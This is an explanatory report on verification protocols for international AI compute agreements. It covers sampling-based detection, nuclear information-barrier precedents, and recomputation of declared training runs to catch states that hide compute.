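# Verification protocols for AI compute agreements between organisations that distrust each other, and why none has been deployed

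## What a verification protocol for AI compute has to do

A verification protocol for AI compute is a set of procedures and equipment that lets one organisation check what another does with its AI chips. Compute is the processing those chips do. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI developers use compute to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips process a large amount of data and adjust the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it up. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both happen in data centres, where the chips are wired together in clusters.

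Suppose two governments that distrust each other promise to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP on their territory. A run of that size would take a little over three months on 30,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar scheme, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that owns the chips would check the notice before letting the developer use them. The paper describes this as technically feasible. It probably is where the chip owner has no stake in the outcome, but between rival governments the owner may be involved in the cheating.

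*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American policy institute RAND, uses two computer security terms for the parties. The prover runs the chips and has to show that it keeps the agreement. The verifier checks the prover's claims. In the example, each government is the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's.

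Verification protocols check chips because other inputs are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms fit on a disk. Chips are physical objects, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

The prover will not simply hand over the records of a training run, since they contain the model itself. It can instead hand over a hash of the records, a short string that a standard function computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly work out the file's contents from the hash, so the records stay secret. If the prover later produces an altered version, its hash will not match the one handed over earlier. A hash used in this way is called a commitment.

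### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues split the job into four subgoals:

- 1A: declared workloads are accurate. The training or inference jobs that the prover reported took place as described, with the model, data and code that it named.
- 1B: declared workloads are within the rules. An honest declaration can still describe something that the agreement forbids.
- 2A: declared clusters do nothing else on a large scale.
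- 2B: no undeclared clusters exist that are big enough to matter.

A government could break the example agreement by training with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and reporting a much smaller job, which is a failure of 1A. It could also run the training on a known cluster and leave the job out of its declaration (2A), or put the chips in an unlisted warehouse (2B). Subgoal 1B matters little here because the agreement requires only disclosure. It becomes the hard part once the rules require, say, that a model pass certain safety tests before release.

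If all four claims hold, the prover cannot have broken the rules on a large scale, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. But a prover that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one subgoal and will choose the easiest, so a regime is about as good as its weakest subgoal. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations under 1A, 1B and 2A but only 20% under 2B, the regime's effective detection rate is 20%. It could be even lower, since a prover might combine small violations of several subgoals into a large one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal below the overall threshold, for example at half of it. Instruments inside a declared data centre don't help with 2B, which depends mostly on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

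### Six layers, and what they lack

The same paper groups the available tools into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could cover all four subgoals by itself, so two or three together would provide redundancy.

One layer sits on the AI chips. Secure boot prevents a chip from running system software that an agreed authority has not approved, and the approved software can then sign a record of what the chip runs. This layer gives the most direct view of the computation. But the record comes from the same chip it describes, the verifier may distrust whoever designed or made that chip, and fixing a flaw in the silicon requires replacing the chip.

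Two layers of verification monitor the chips from outside. Network taps copy data that the chips exchange so that the verifier can compare it with the declared workload. Analog sensors measure things like power draw, and the verifier reruns some of the declared jobs on secured chips to work out whether the declared jobs account for all the activity. Engineers could add some versions of both layers to existing data centres, but they would be less precise, and a small share of undeclared computing could go undetected within the margin of error.

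The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which all depend on people. States could start on these with little preparation. Baker and colleagues count 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 712 to Google's Gemini, and large groups are bad at keeping secrets, though it is unclear how bad. A state can also restrict a forbidden project to a few vetted people, and the number who need to know will fall as AI takes over engineering work.

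So the only layers that are ready are ones whose reliability nobody can estimate, while those that might allow a numerical estimate are unfinished. Baker and colleagues list many open problems. Someone still has to design suitable taps and sensors, or find existing products that will do, and build small secured clusters to analyse what they collect. There is no complete method for showing, from the traffic between chips, that a cluster ran only the claimed workload, or for spotting code and data that a prover has engineered to fool a partial rerun. Checking that a finished chip matches its published design is also unsolved. Baker and colleagues write that many of these technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and they expect a determined state to get round the technical layers until that work is much further along.

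### What each side will insist on

From the example agreement one can derive a list of requirements that any technical layer has to meet.

The protocol must prevent the prover from altering its logs after learning which ones the verifier wants to check. The prover therefore has to commit to its records before any are chosen at random for checking. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this to further training that a customer has bought from an outside provider. The provider hashes the record of every training step together with a random 256-bit number, and a random draw then decides which steps to replay. The random number prevents anyone from confirming a guess at the record by hashing the guess. The hash reveals later changes to the record, but as *ReplayAudit* notes, a valid hash does not certify that the computation ever ran, so somebody has to run it again.

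A protocol has to protect both sides' secrets. The prover's records hold its weights, its code and its customers' data, and a rival could gain more by stealing them than by enforcing the agreement. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine. The verifier may also need to keep its tests for dangerous abilities secret, because a prover that saw the questions beforehand could prepare the model to pass. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argues that a slow trickle of hidden data out of the prover's servers is acceptable because it is too little to make a secret workload useful. The machines that examine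 the prover's secrets must leak far less, since even a few stray bits could do harm.

The protocol has to work without either side trusting the other's equipment, which may be the hardest requirement. A chip maker can build in a back door by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, and an inspector would have almost no chance of finding it, even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes a design that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. Each side uses its own processors and compares the results with the other's. Both sides then need to trust only simple parts that an inspector can examine, such as a splitter that divides the light in an optical fibre.

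The protocol also has to be affordable. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He also wants it to work with chips already in use and to take weeks or months to install. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. A retrofit at 1% of that would cost $1.2 billion.

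Last, the parties need a way to settle disputes. A hash mismatch could come from fraud, a bug in the checking software, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and the mismatch alone does not show which. The prover has less to fear from the checks if it can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Baker and colleagues propose steps of rising severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks on the point at issue, a temporary halt of the cluster, and partial penalties. The two governments would have to agree on these steps before the first mismatch. Cankaya lists attribution among the questions his design leaves open.

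### The covert adversary

These demands would be hopeless if the protocol had to make cheating physically impossible. Between parties to an agreement it does not. Aumann and Lindell, two cryptographers, described what they called a covert adversary: one that will cheat, but only if it expects to escape detection. Cankaya applies the model to compute. Write q for the chance of detection, L for what detection would cost the cheat, and G for what it expects to gain. Cheating does not pay when

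q × L > G.

If a government values a hidden training run at 10 and the harm from exposure at 15, any detection chance above two in three is enough to deter it. Several imperfect checks can also add up to a good one, because a covert adversary has to evade every check every time, whereas an open attacker can fail and try again. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with the theft of models through their own outputs, relies on the similar idea that partial monitoring can keep people honest if it is unpredictable and being caught has serious consequences for them.

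The model depends heavily on L and G, which engineers cannot change. A cheat loses L only if someone punishes it. Baker and colleagues mention sanctions, export controls and retaliation in kind, but leave enforcement largely outside their study. G could be enormous, and since q cannot exceed 1, a government that values a secret lead in AI above any penalty its rival could impose will cheat however closely it is monitored. Audits also check past activity, so a cheat may have benefited before anyone draws the sample. And q is probably lower than its calculated value because, as Cankaya concedes, an attacker can test methods in secret on a copy of the verifier's equipment and use only those that worked.

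### How many records to check

Random sampling is what keeps q high at a tolerable cost. Suppose that a share p of the committed records is false, and that the verifier picks n of them at random and reruns each one. Suppose also that a rerun always exposes a false record. A single pick misses with probability 1 − p, and all n picks miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one hit is

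P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,200, the chance of missing every time is 0.999^3200, or about 0.04, so the verifier finds a 0.1% rate of false records with about 96% probability. Cankaya and colleagues give this example and point out that the total volume of records does not come into it: 3,200 checks are enough however large the data centre. (The formula treats each pick as independent. *ReplayAudit* has the exact version for a verifier that never picks the same record twice, which gives a slightly higher chance and in a large data centre practically the same one.)

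In the table below the detection figures are Cankaya's, rounded, and the last column follows from the condition q × L > G.

| Records checked | Chance of finding a 1% rate | Chance of finding a 0.1% rate | Penalty needed at 0.1%, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 |
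| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 |

The number of checks needed stays the same "however large the data centre" only if the violation is a fixed share of the records. A violation of fixed size gets harder to find as the data centre grows. In a year, 200,000 of the chips from the opening example could do about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would be 4% of their work. If each record covers the same amount of computing, 75 checks would find the run with 95% probability. In a fleet forty times as large, the run's share would fall to 0.1% and finding it would take about 3,000 checks, which is still practical. Random checks work poorly against rare misuse of a permitted model. Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of those is 17 million. A verifier looking for a few hundred requests from a weapons laboratory would learn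 almost nothing from a random sample of 3,200.

The formula also assumes that one failed check is enough to establish a violation. If honest records sometimes fail too, the verifier has to wait for a pattern of failures, which requires a larger sample. For a 1% rate and 99% confidence, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives a sample of 460 messages if one suspicious message is enough and 12,460 if the verifier needs a hundred. Sampling also can't detect a job that was never recorded. It therefore serves 1A, but helps with 2A only if a device outside the prover's control ensures that every job is recorded.

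### Four stages, and how far along the field is

Proposals for meeting these requirements vary widely in how much of them has been tried, and can be sorted into four stages. A paper design is a specification that nobody has built. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a paper design for a gateway device that would record data-centre traffic. They thought a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration model.

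Offline validation means testing on recorded data or a laboratory rack, with no real opponent and nothing at stake. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran inference jobs on rented Nvidia chips and got results identical to the last bit, as long as he fixed details such as the software version and the number of requests processed together. This leaves a prover with one less excuse for a mismatch, but it does not show how well the method would work against a prover who lies about those details.

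In a cooperative pilot, real organisations use a method on real systems, and all the participants want it to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of confidential model evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined is an example.

In this report, a protocol is "deployed" only if it is in live contested deployment, which means continuous use on working data centres where the owner may gain by cheating and the verifier may gain by spying. Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar conditions for decades.

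Estimates of how long it will take to make AI compute agreements verifiable are fairly optimistic. Harack and colleagues assessed whether states could verify several kinds of agreement. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations if an agreement were implemented immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use the same technology for secret work. One version of their scheme needs special verification hardware in the data centres and an additional data centre that both sides have verified and that can process secrets without revealing them.

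In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given enough political will, although the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first. Both claims can hold because, where a technology is missing, inspectors can often count chips and set up cameras on site instead. However, a government that will not let a rival's device near its chips may also object to the rival's inspectors.

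The agreement among these works should count for somewhat less because the field is small and the same people contributed to several of them. Scher and Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, also co-wrote Harack's report, and Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief. Even so, the UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether checks built into hardware could work between states. The estimates it collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

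## Nuclear arms inspection and the information barrier

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for checking a rival's secret equipment. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs would do most of the checking, but they could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence policy, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

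Experts could not have settled the matter, because governments had to judge what chance of catching a cheat was enough. As an invented example, suppose that seismographs record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test, and that inspectors choose which sites to visit at random. Three visits have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14% chance. If the cheat tests once a year for ten years, the chance of catching it at least once is 46% with three visits a year and 78% with seven. Real inspectors would do better, since they would pick the most suspicious tremors. But some doubt remains unless they visit all 50 sites, and every visit also gives them a chance to spy.

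The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks did not produce a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspectors.

Later agreements also focused on what each side could check without seeing the other's secrets. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the two governments verified some agreements with satellites alone and others with satellites and declarations of their own weapons. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaties used missiles and bombers as a proxy for the warheads they carried. New START, the last such treaty, expired in February 2026. In its final data exchanges, the two sides reported a combined 2,893 deployed warheads, excluding stored warheads,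 short-range weapons and retired warheads.

A treaty that required governments to dismantle warheads would need a different kind of check. A government could hand over a fake and keep the real weapon, so inspectors would have to confirm that the warhead was genuine without looking inside it, because its owner would not let them.

### How an information barrier checks a warhead

Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at energies characteristic of each isotope, so a detector outside a sealed container can show which isotopes are inside. But a full measurement could also reveal how much material the weapon contains and how it is arranged, which are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. An information barrier is equipment that takes the full measurement, analyses it internally and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

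Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York began developing one of the earliest barriers in the late 1980s. Its name was CIVET, for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology, and it worked by attributes, meaning properties that any real warhead of the kind in question should have. An inspection of this type goes as follows:

1. The two sides negotiate the attributes and thresholds in advance, for example that the object contains plutonium, and more than a certain mass of it.
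2. The host, which owns the warhead, places the closed container in front of the detector. CIVET used high-purity germanium, which separates gamma-ray energies very finely.
3. A computer inside the barrier works out the properties from the readings and compares them with the thresholds.
4. The display shows whether the object passed. The readings stay inside, and a well-designed machine keeps none of them once the power is off.

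In *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues describe a single custom circuit board with deliberately limited functions. Brookhaven's engineers gave it no general-purpose operating system. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, the United States used CIVET on warheads and their components in Department of Energy exercises and demonstrations.

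Sandia National Laboratories built the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. TRIS compares each object with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead already known to be genuine. Inspectors could get a genuine warhead for the template by choosing one at random from the missiles in service and watching its removal. TRIS uses a cheaper, coarser detector and counts gamma rays in 16 energy bands. It measures each later object the same way and compares the two sets of 16 numbers. The machine's "red side" handles everything secret, and its "black side" lets only harmless messages through to the display.

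The comparison itself can be very simple. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a machine on the same principle with 12 bands. If T is the count in one band of the template and M the count in the same band for the new object, the machine calculates

score = sum over all bands of (M − T)² / T.

A band with 100 counts in the template and 110 in the new object adds 1 to the score. If the new object had 150 counts, the band would add 25. The object passes if its total score is below a threshold. Genuine warheads of the same type differ slightly in age and manufacture, so the parties would have to negotiate that threshold, as they once negotiated the number of site visits.

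Template measurements take minutes, while attribute measurements can take hours, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret. Attribute checks need no template, but Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, note that a list of attributes may be incomplete, so that a fake could pass every test on it, and may reveal something about the weapon.

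The method works well where nobody is trying to cheat. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that a forerunner of TRIS has confirmed the identity of plutonium cores in containers at Pantex, the American warhead plant, since 1994. The United States has been checking its own stocks there with its own machine.

### What the joint programmes built

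In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to inspect plutonium that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes, even while its form was still secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others acquire the bomb, so an international inspector could not have seen design details even if both countries had been willing to show them.

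The three parties' design was called AVNG, short for attribute verification by neutron and gamma-ray measurement. It was meant to test whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapon-grade, and whether there was enough of it. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* defines weapon-grade as usually meaning at least 93% plutonium-239. American researchers also built a system that measured six attributes. A Russian inspector would have had to trust a lot of equipment, including four computers that collected data from the detectors and a fifth that combined the results.

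The initiative had high-level political support, and in September 2001 the American energy secretary, the Russian atomic energy minister and the head of the IAEA met in Vienna to review its progress. *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014) counts 98 joint events over six years. But the initiative ended in 2002, after the political climate had changed in both countries. Scientists continued the work and demonstrated an AVNG prototype in 2009. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, says the project explored some of the issues in joint development but was not quite an example of it.

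The United Kingdom and Norway, two friendly governments, began a similar effort in 2007. It was a cooperative pilot, and the first such effort between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. They ran two managed-access exercises to test how a host can admit inspectors to a sensitive site, using an imaginary treaty between fictitious states and a notional type of warhead. They also built two information barriers. One detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for the material in a weapon, and the other checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample was above an agreed threshold. They published the circuit diagrams and the software.

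No treaty inspection has used such a barrier to authenticate a warhead. The Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero* lists neutron measurements on Russian SS-25 missiles as a precedent, but those measurements distinguished one type of missile from another. Kütt and Glaser say a successful barrier requires a host that does not object to measurements on its classified items and an inspector who has high confidence in the result. They wrote in 2019 that nobody had met both conditions at once after thirty years of research. Seven years later, Kowitt and colleagues still describe warhead measurement as something for future treaties.

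One reason is that no treaty in force has required it. The Trilateral Initiative seems to have failed for political reasons, so even a perfect AVNG might have gone unused. But there is no such treaty partly because the technology was missing. Kowitt and colleagues think negotiators kept to missiles and bombers partly because it was so difficult to check a warhead without exposing its design. The nuclear record is not enough to separate the two causes cleanly.

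### Why neither side could trust the electronics

The host fears that the inspection equipment will leak secrets, for instance by radio or by failing in a way that displays raw data. The inspector fears that it contains a hidden switch that makes scrap pass as a warhead. Specialists call the host's check of the equipment "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication".

Either check is fairly easy on its own, but MacArthur and colleagues explain that each party wants to be the last to examine the machine in private, because whoever has it last could alter it. They propose that the two sides design the machine together and that the host then certify several identical copies. The inspector would pick one at random to use on the warhead and take at least one other home to dismantle.

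Suppose there are ten copies of the equipment, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The host cheats successfully only if the inspector uses a rigged copy and dismantles a clean one. Its best chance is 28%, which it gets by rigging five copies. If the inspector takes three copies home, the host's best chance falls to 13%. Choosing equipment at random therefore serves the same purpose as choosing records at random in a data centre. Somebody must also guard all the copies continuously, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practical side is poorly understood.

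The calculation assumes that an inspector who takes a rigged machine apart will recognise it as rigged, which is doubtful with modern electronics. A barrier may contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Kowitt and colleagues state that current inspection techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared circuits in such a chip. Vavrek and colleagues write that the absence of hidden functions in an electronic or software barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Testing doesn't solve the problem, because a hidden switch can stay off until its owner needs it.

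The builders of these systems found weaknesses that were much easier to spot. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the device that sorted gamma rays by energy in the first TRIS sat outside the protected enclosure, and a programmable chip held data that the software checks did not cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011 and presented a third in 2024.

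Some researchers have tried to make the machine simple enough to understand completely. Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Hobbyists have mapped all 4,237 transistors in its processor, which was designed in the 1970s, when nobody would have thought of sabotaging a future warhead inspection. The machine could tell slightly different radioactive sources apart in two to three minutes. Kowitt and colleagues used no processor. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts that an inspector can X-ray or cut open, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. In a demonstration at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, it distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium by counting neutrons in two agreed time windows. They concede that someone could still swap a part during shipping, and they leave the detector and its power supply for later work.

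Other groups protect the secret by physical means. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Vavrek and colleagues passed a beam of high-energy photons through the test object and then through a foil whose thickness only the host knew. The signal depends on both, so an inspector can see whether two objects give the same result but cannot work out what either contains. The experiment distinguished depleted uranium from lead. A team at Princeton used detectors without electronics to show that two objects were identical. Vavrek and colleagues object that the original version of this method could not reliably distinguish weapon material from a well-chosen substitute.

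These are impressive results, but the researchers got them with stand-ins for warheads and without a host who was trying to deceive them.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two superpowers had more success measuring the yield of underground nuclear explosions. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited these explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were complying, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, officially because of doubts about verification.

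American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves that reached stations abroad. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how much these estimates depended on local geology. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the formula that worked for its Nevada test site gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. The hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, and the rock under Alaska and the Soviet test sites does not, so the formula overestimated Soviet tests too. The American government corrected for only about half of the difference indicated by the data, then accused Moscow throughout the 1980s of "likely" violations.

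President Reagan wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the nearest point outwards, and a recorder on the surface measures how fast the cable shortens. Engineers can then calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. An error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable shifts an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

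At the Washington summit of December 1987 the two governments agreed to try out their methods together. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from each country brought their instruments to the other's test site. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the Nevada explosion cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

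CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while the Soviet seismic stations that American officials had called unreliable gave 140. The US government insisted that the test had complied. It probably had, because CORRTEX had a claimed accuracy of a factor of 1.3, so a real yield of 140 could easily produce such a reading. Neither government treated the reading as a violation. The treaty arrangements already allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, and an AI agreement would need a similar rule for hash mismatches. The two sides completed new verification protocols, the Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

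The equipment deserves only part of the credit. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, argue that seismology would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX after proper calibration. They also argue that some American officials liked CORRTEX because it was useless against secret tests, so time spent on it delayed talks about a complete ban. The treaty also required little, since the 150-kiloton limit hardly affected the American weapons programme and both sides had almost two years to test larger designs before it took effect.

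The measurement was also easier than inspecting a warhead. The cable sat in the rock and measured the yield, which both sides had agreed to disclose, whereas equipment behind an information barrier has to measure the weapon itself. Some information still had to be protected, and the Arms Control Association regards the experiment as the first demonstration of a technological information barrier. But the first explosion came only eight months after the summit, which suggests that rivals can quickly test equipment at each other's most sensitive sites once their leaders want an agreement.

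### From warheads to chips

Much of this carries over to AI compute. The prover and the verifier will each want the last private look at any device in a data centre, for the same reasons. Joint design, random choice among copies and a pass-or-fail output could all help. An equivalent of the 1988 experiment could also help. Each government would run a training job of known size while the other measured it with its own instruments, to calibrate them before anyone's compliance depended on the readings.

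In the 1980s American officials told Congress that if a Soviet nuclear test measured 150 kilotons, the real yield might be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that even with the crudest method, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and was about as likely to measure more than 600. A state therefore couldn't rely on measurement error to hide a larger test. Similarly, a prover can't rely on a power sensor's error to hide a job, provided the errors are random and the prover can't predict them.

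The biggest difference between nuclear and AI verification is that nuclear material is easier to recognise. Weapon-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, have few other uses and emit radiation that identifies them. An AI chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The essay in War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has an obvious purpose, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large AI cluster is about as hard to hide as a silo, because of its size and power supply, but its uses are as mixed as a fermenter's. Finding the chips therefore reveals much less than finding plutonium would, and the verifier also has to learn something about the computation, which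 contains the prover's secrets.

The remedy of using simple machines doesn't carry over either. An Apple IIe can compare 12 numbers with 12 others, but it is too slow to rerun any useful part of a training job. Its processor runs at about a million cycles a second. Even if it could complete a floating-point operation in every cycle, it would take almost 13 years to repeat what one chip from the opening example does in a second. Repeating AI computations takes AI chips, and nobody can prove those clean, so some designs avoid a shared processor.

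Inspectors could measure a warhead once, seal it and follow it to the dismantling plant, but they would have to keep checking AI chips for as long as the agreement lasts, because a chip that passes inspection today can start a forbidden job tomorrow. A secretly trained model is also harder to eliminate than a warhead because it is easy to copy.

Chips are easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because a computation can be repeated exactly if the conditions are fixed, as in Cankaya's reruns. Nobody can detonate the same bomb twice to check the first reading, and no two warheads give exactly the same radiation counts.

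## Recomputing declared training and inference

Recomputation means rerunning part of a declared workload to check whether it gives the result the prover reported. Researchers first applied it to AI training to settle questions of ownership. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which lets a developer show that it trained a model itself rather than copying someone else's. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), Jia and colleagues also intended it for customers who wanted to check training they had paid another company to do.

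During training, the developer keeps a log of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals, and of the data used between them. A checker can load a checkpoint, repeat the training on the same data and see whether the weights end up close to the next checkpoint. A thief who had only the finished weights would have to fake a log, and the scheme was meant to make that take at least as much computation as training the model.

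*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted this to agreements between governments. The prover keeps a training transcript, made up of the run's settings, its data in the order of use, and its checkpoints, but gives the verifier only a hash of it. Later the prover loads the transcript into an audit cluster, an isolated set of computers that releases only an agreed verdict, and the cluster reruns a few randomly chosen segments.

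Shavit also proposed that chip firmware save a hash of the weights in memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the prover would have to produce a transcript that leads to the hashed weights. Shavit estimated that, with ten million AI chips in the world, it would take about 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit did not test the design on any prover.

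### What it costs to check a run

The run of 10^26 FLOP from the opening example can be split into 10,000 equal segments of 10^22 FLOP. If 1% of the segments are false, rerunning 100 random ones takes 1% of the original compute and has a 63% chance of finding at least one false segment. Rerunning 300 takes 3% of the compute and raises the chance to 95%. On an audit cluster of 1,000 chips like those in the example, one segment would take about seven hours. All 300 would take 87 days, almost as long as the original run took on 30,000 chips.

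Shorter segments reduce the compute needed for checks. With 100,000 segments, 300 reruns would use 0.3% of the run's compute. But every segment needs its own checkpoint, and Shavit expects that a checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes. At 5 terabytes each, 10,000 checkpoints fill 50 petabytes and 100,000 fill 500.

*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage by drawing the sample during training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the prover hashes all of that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree, a structure in which a single hash at the top fixes every file below it, and publishes the top hash. After that, a random draw selects the segments the verifier will check, and the prover deletes the rest. Large language models are trained on most of their data only once, so they would need a shorter interval than an epoch. The deletions also mean that a verifier who becomes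 suspicious later cannot check other segments.

### How to fake a transcript

The 95% applies to a cheat who falsifies 1% of the segments, but a cheat may not need to falsify any. Suppose a government trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and declares only the last third, presenting the checkpoint from the start of that third as the model's random initial weights. The government really did the training it declared, so the verifier could rerun all of it and find nothing wrong.

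The remedy is to require that the starting weights come from a public random number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can generate them too. The government then has to insert a false segment somewhere to get from the permitted starting weights to its real checkpoint. With one false segment in 10,000, 300 random checks would find it only 3% of the time. The verifier therefore has to combine random reruns with tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. For example, it can measure how far the weights moved in each segment and rerun any segment where they moved unusually far.

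A prover can also invent data. Given the current weights, an attacker can construct a batch of training examples that moves them in any direction it chooses, for instance towards a model that it trained in some other way. The rerun will reproduce the result, because training on the invented batch does change the weights in that way. To prevent this, a protocol can require the prover to commit to its data and their order before training starts, when it does not yet know how the weights will change. Shavit points out that it is unclear how to do this for online reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training data during training. This gap is serious because developers now use reinforcement learning so heavily.

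Researchers found these attacks by trying to cheat the protocols themselves, and several attacks got past the original proof-of-learning checks. Those checks only had to withstand a cheat who uses less compute than the original training took and doesn't have the true log. A treaty verifier would face a harder problem, because a government that hides a run has the true log and might willingly use twice the compute.

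Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out a stricter goal, which they called proof-of-training-data. The verifier must almost always accept an honest transcript and almost always reject a false one, whatever feasible amount of computing went into faking it. Their main new tool relies on the fact that a model remembers recent training examples better than older ones. The verifier measures

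memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on the training example,

where the loss is a number that is high when the model predicts an example badly. In tests on the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia, memorisation of an example typically jumped at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it, then faded. If a declared segment shows no such jump, the prover probably didn't train on that data.

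The verifier can use the same measurement to limit how much data a prover could have skipped. Suppose 10% of unseen examples show a jump in memorisation below some threshold, but only 2% of the examples in a declared segment do. Skipped examples should behave like unseen ones, so if the prover had skipped half the segment, at least 5% of its examples would fall below the threshold. At 2%, the prover can have skipped at most about a fifth. The verifier needs only a small sample of the data for this, and the procedures add as little as 1.3% to the run's computation.

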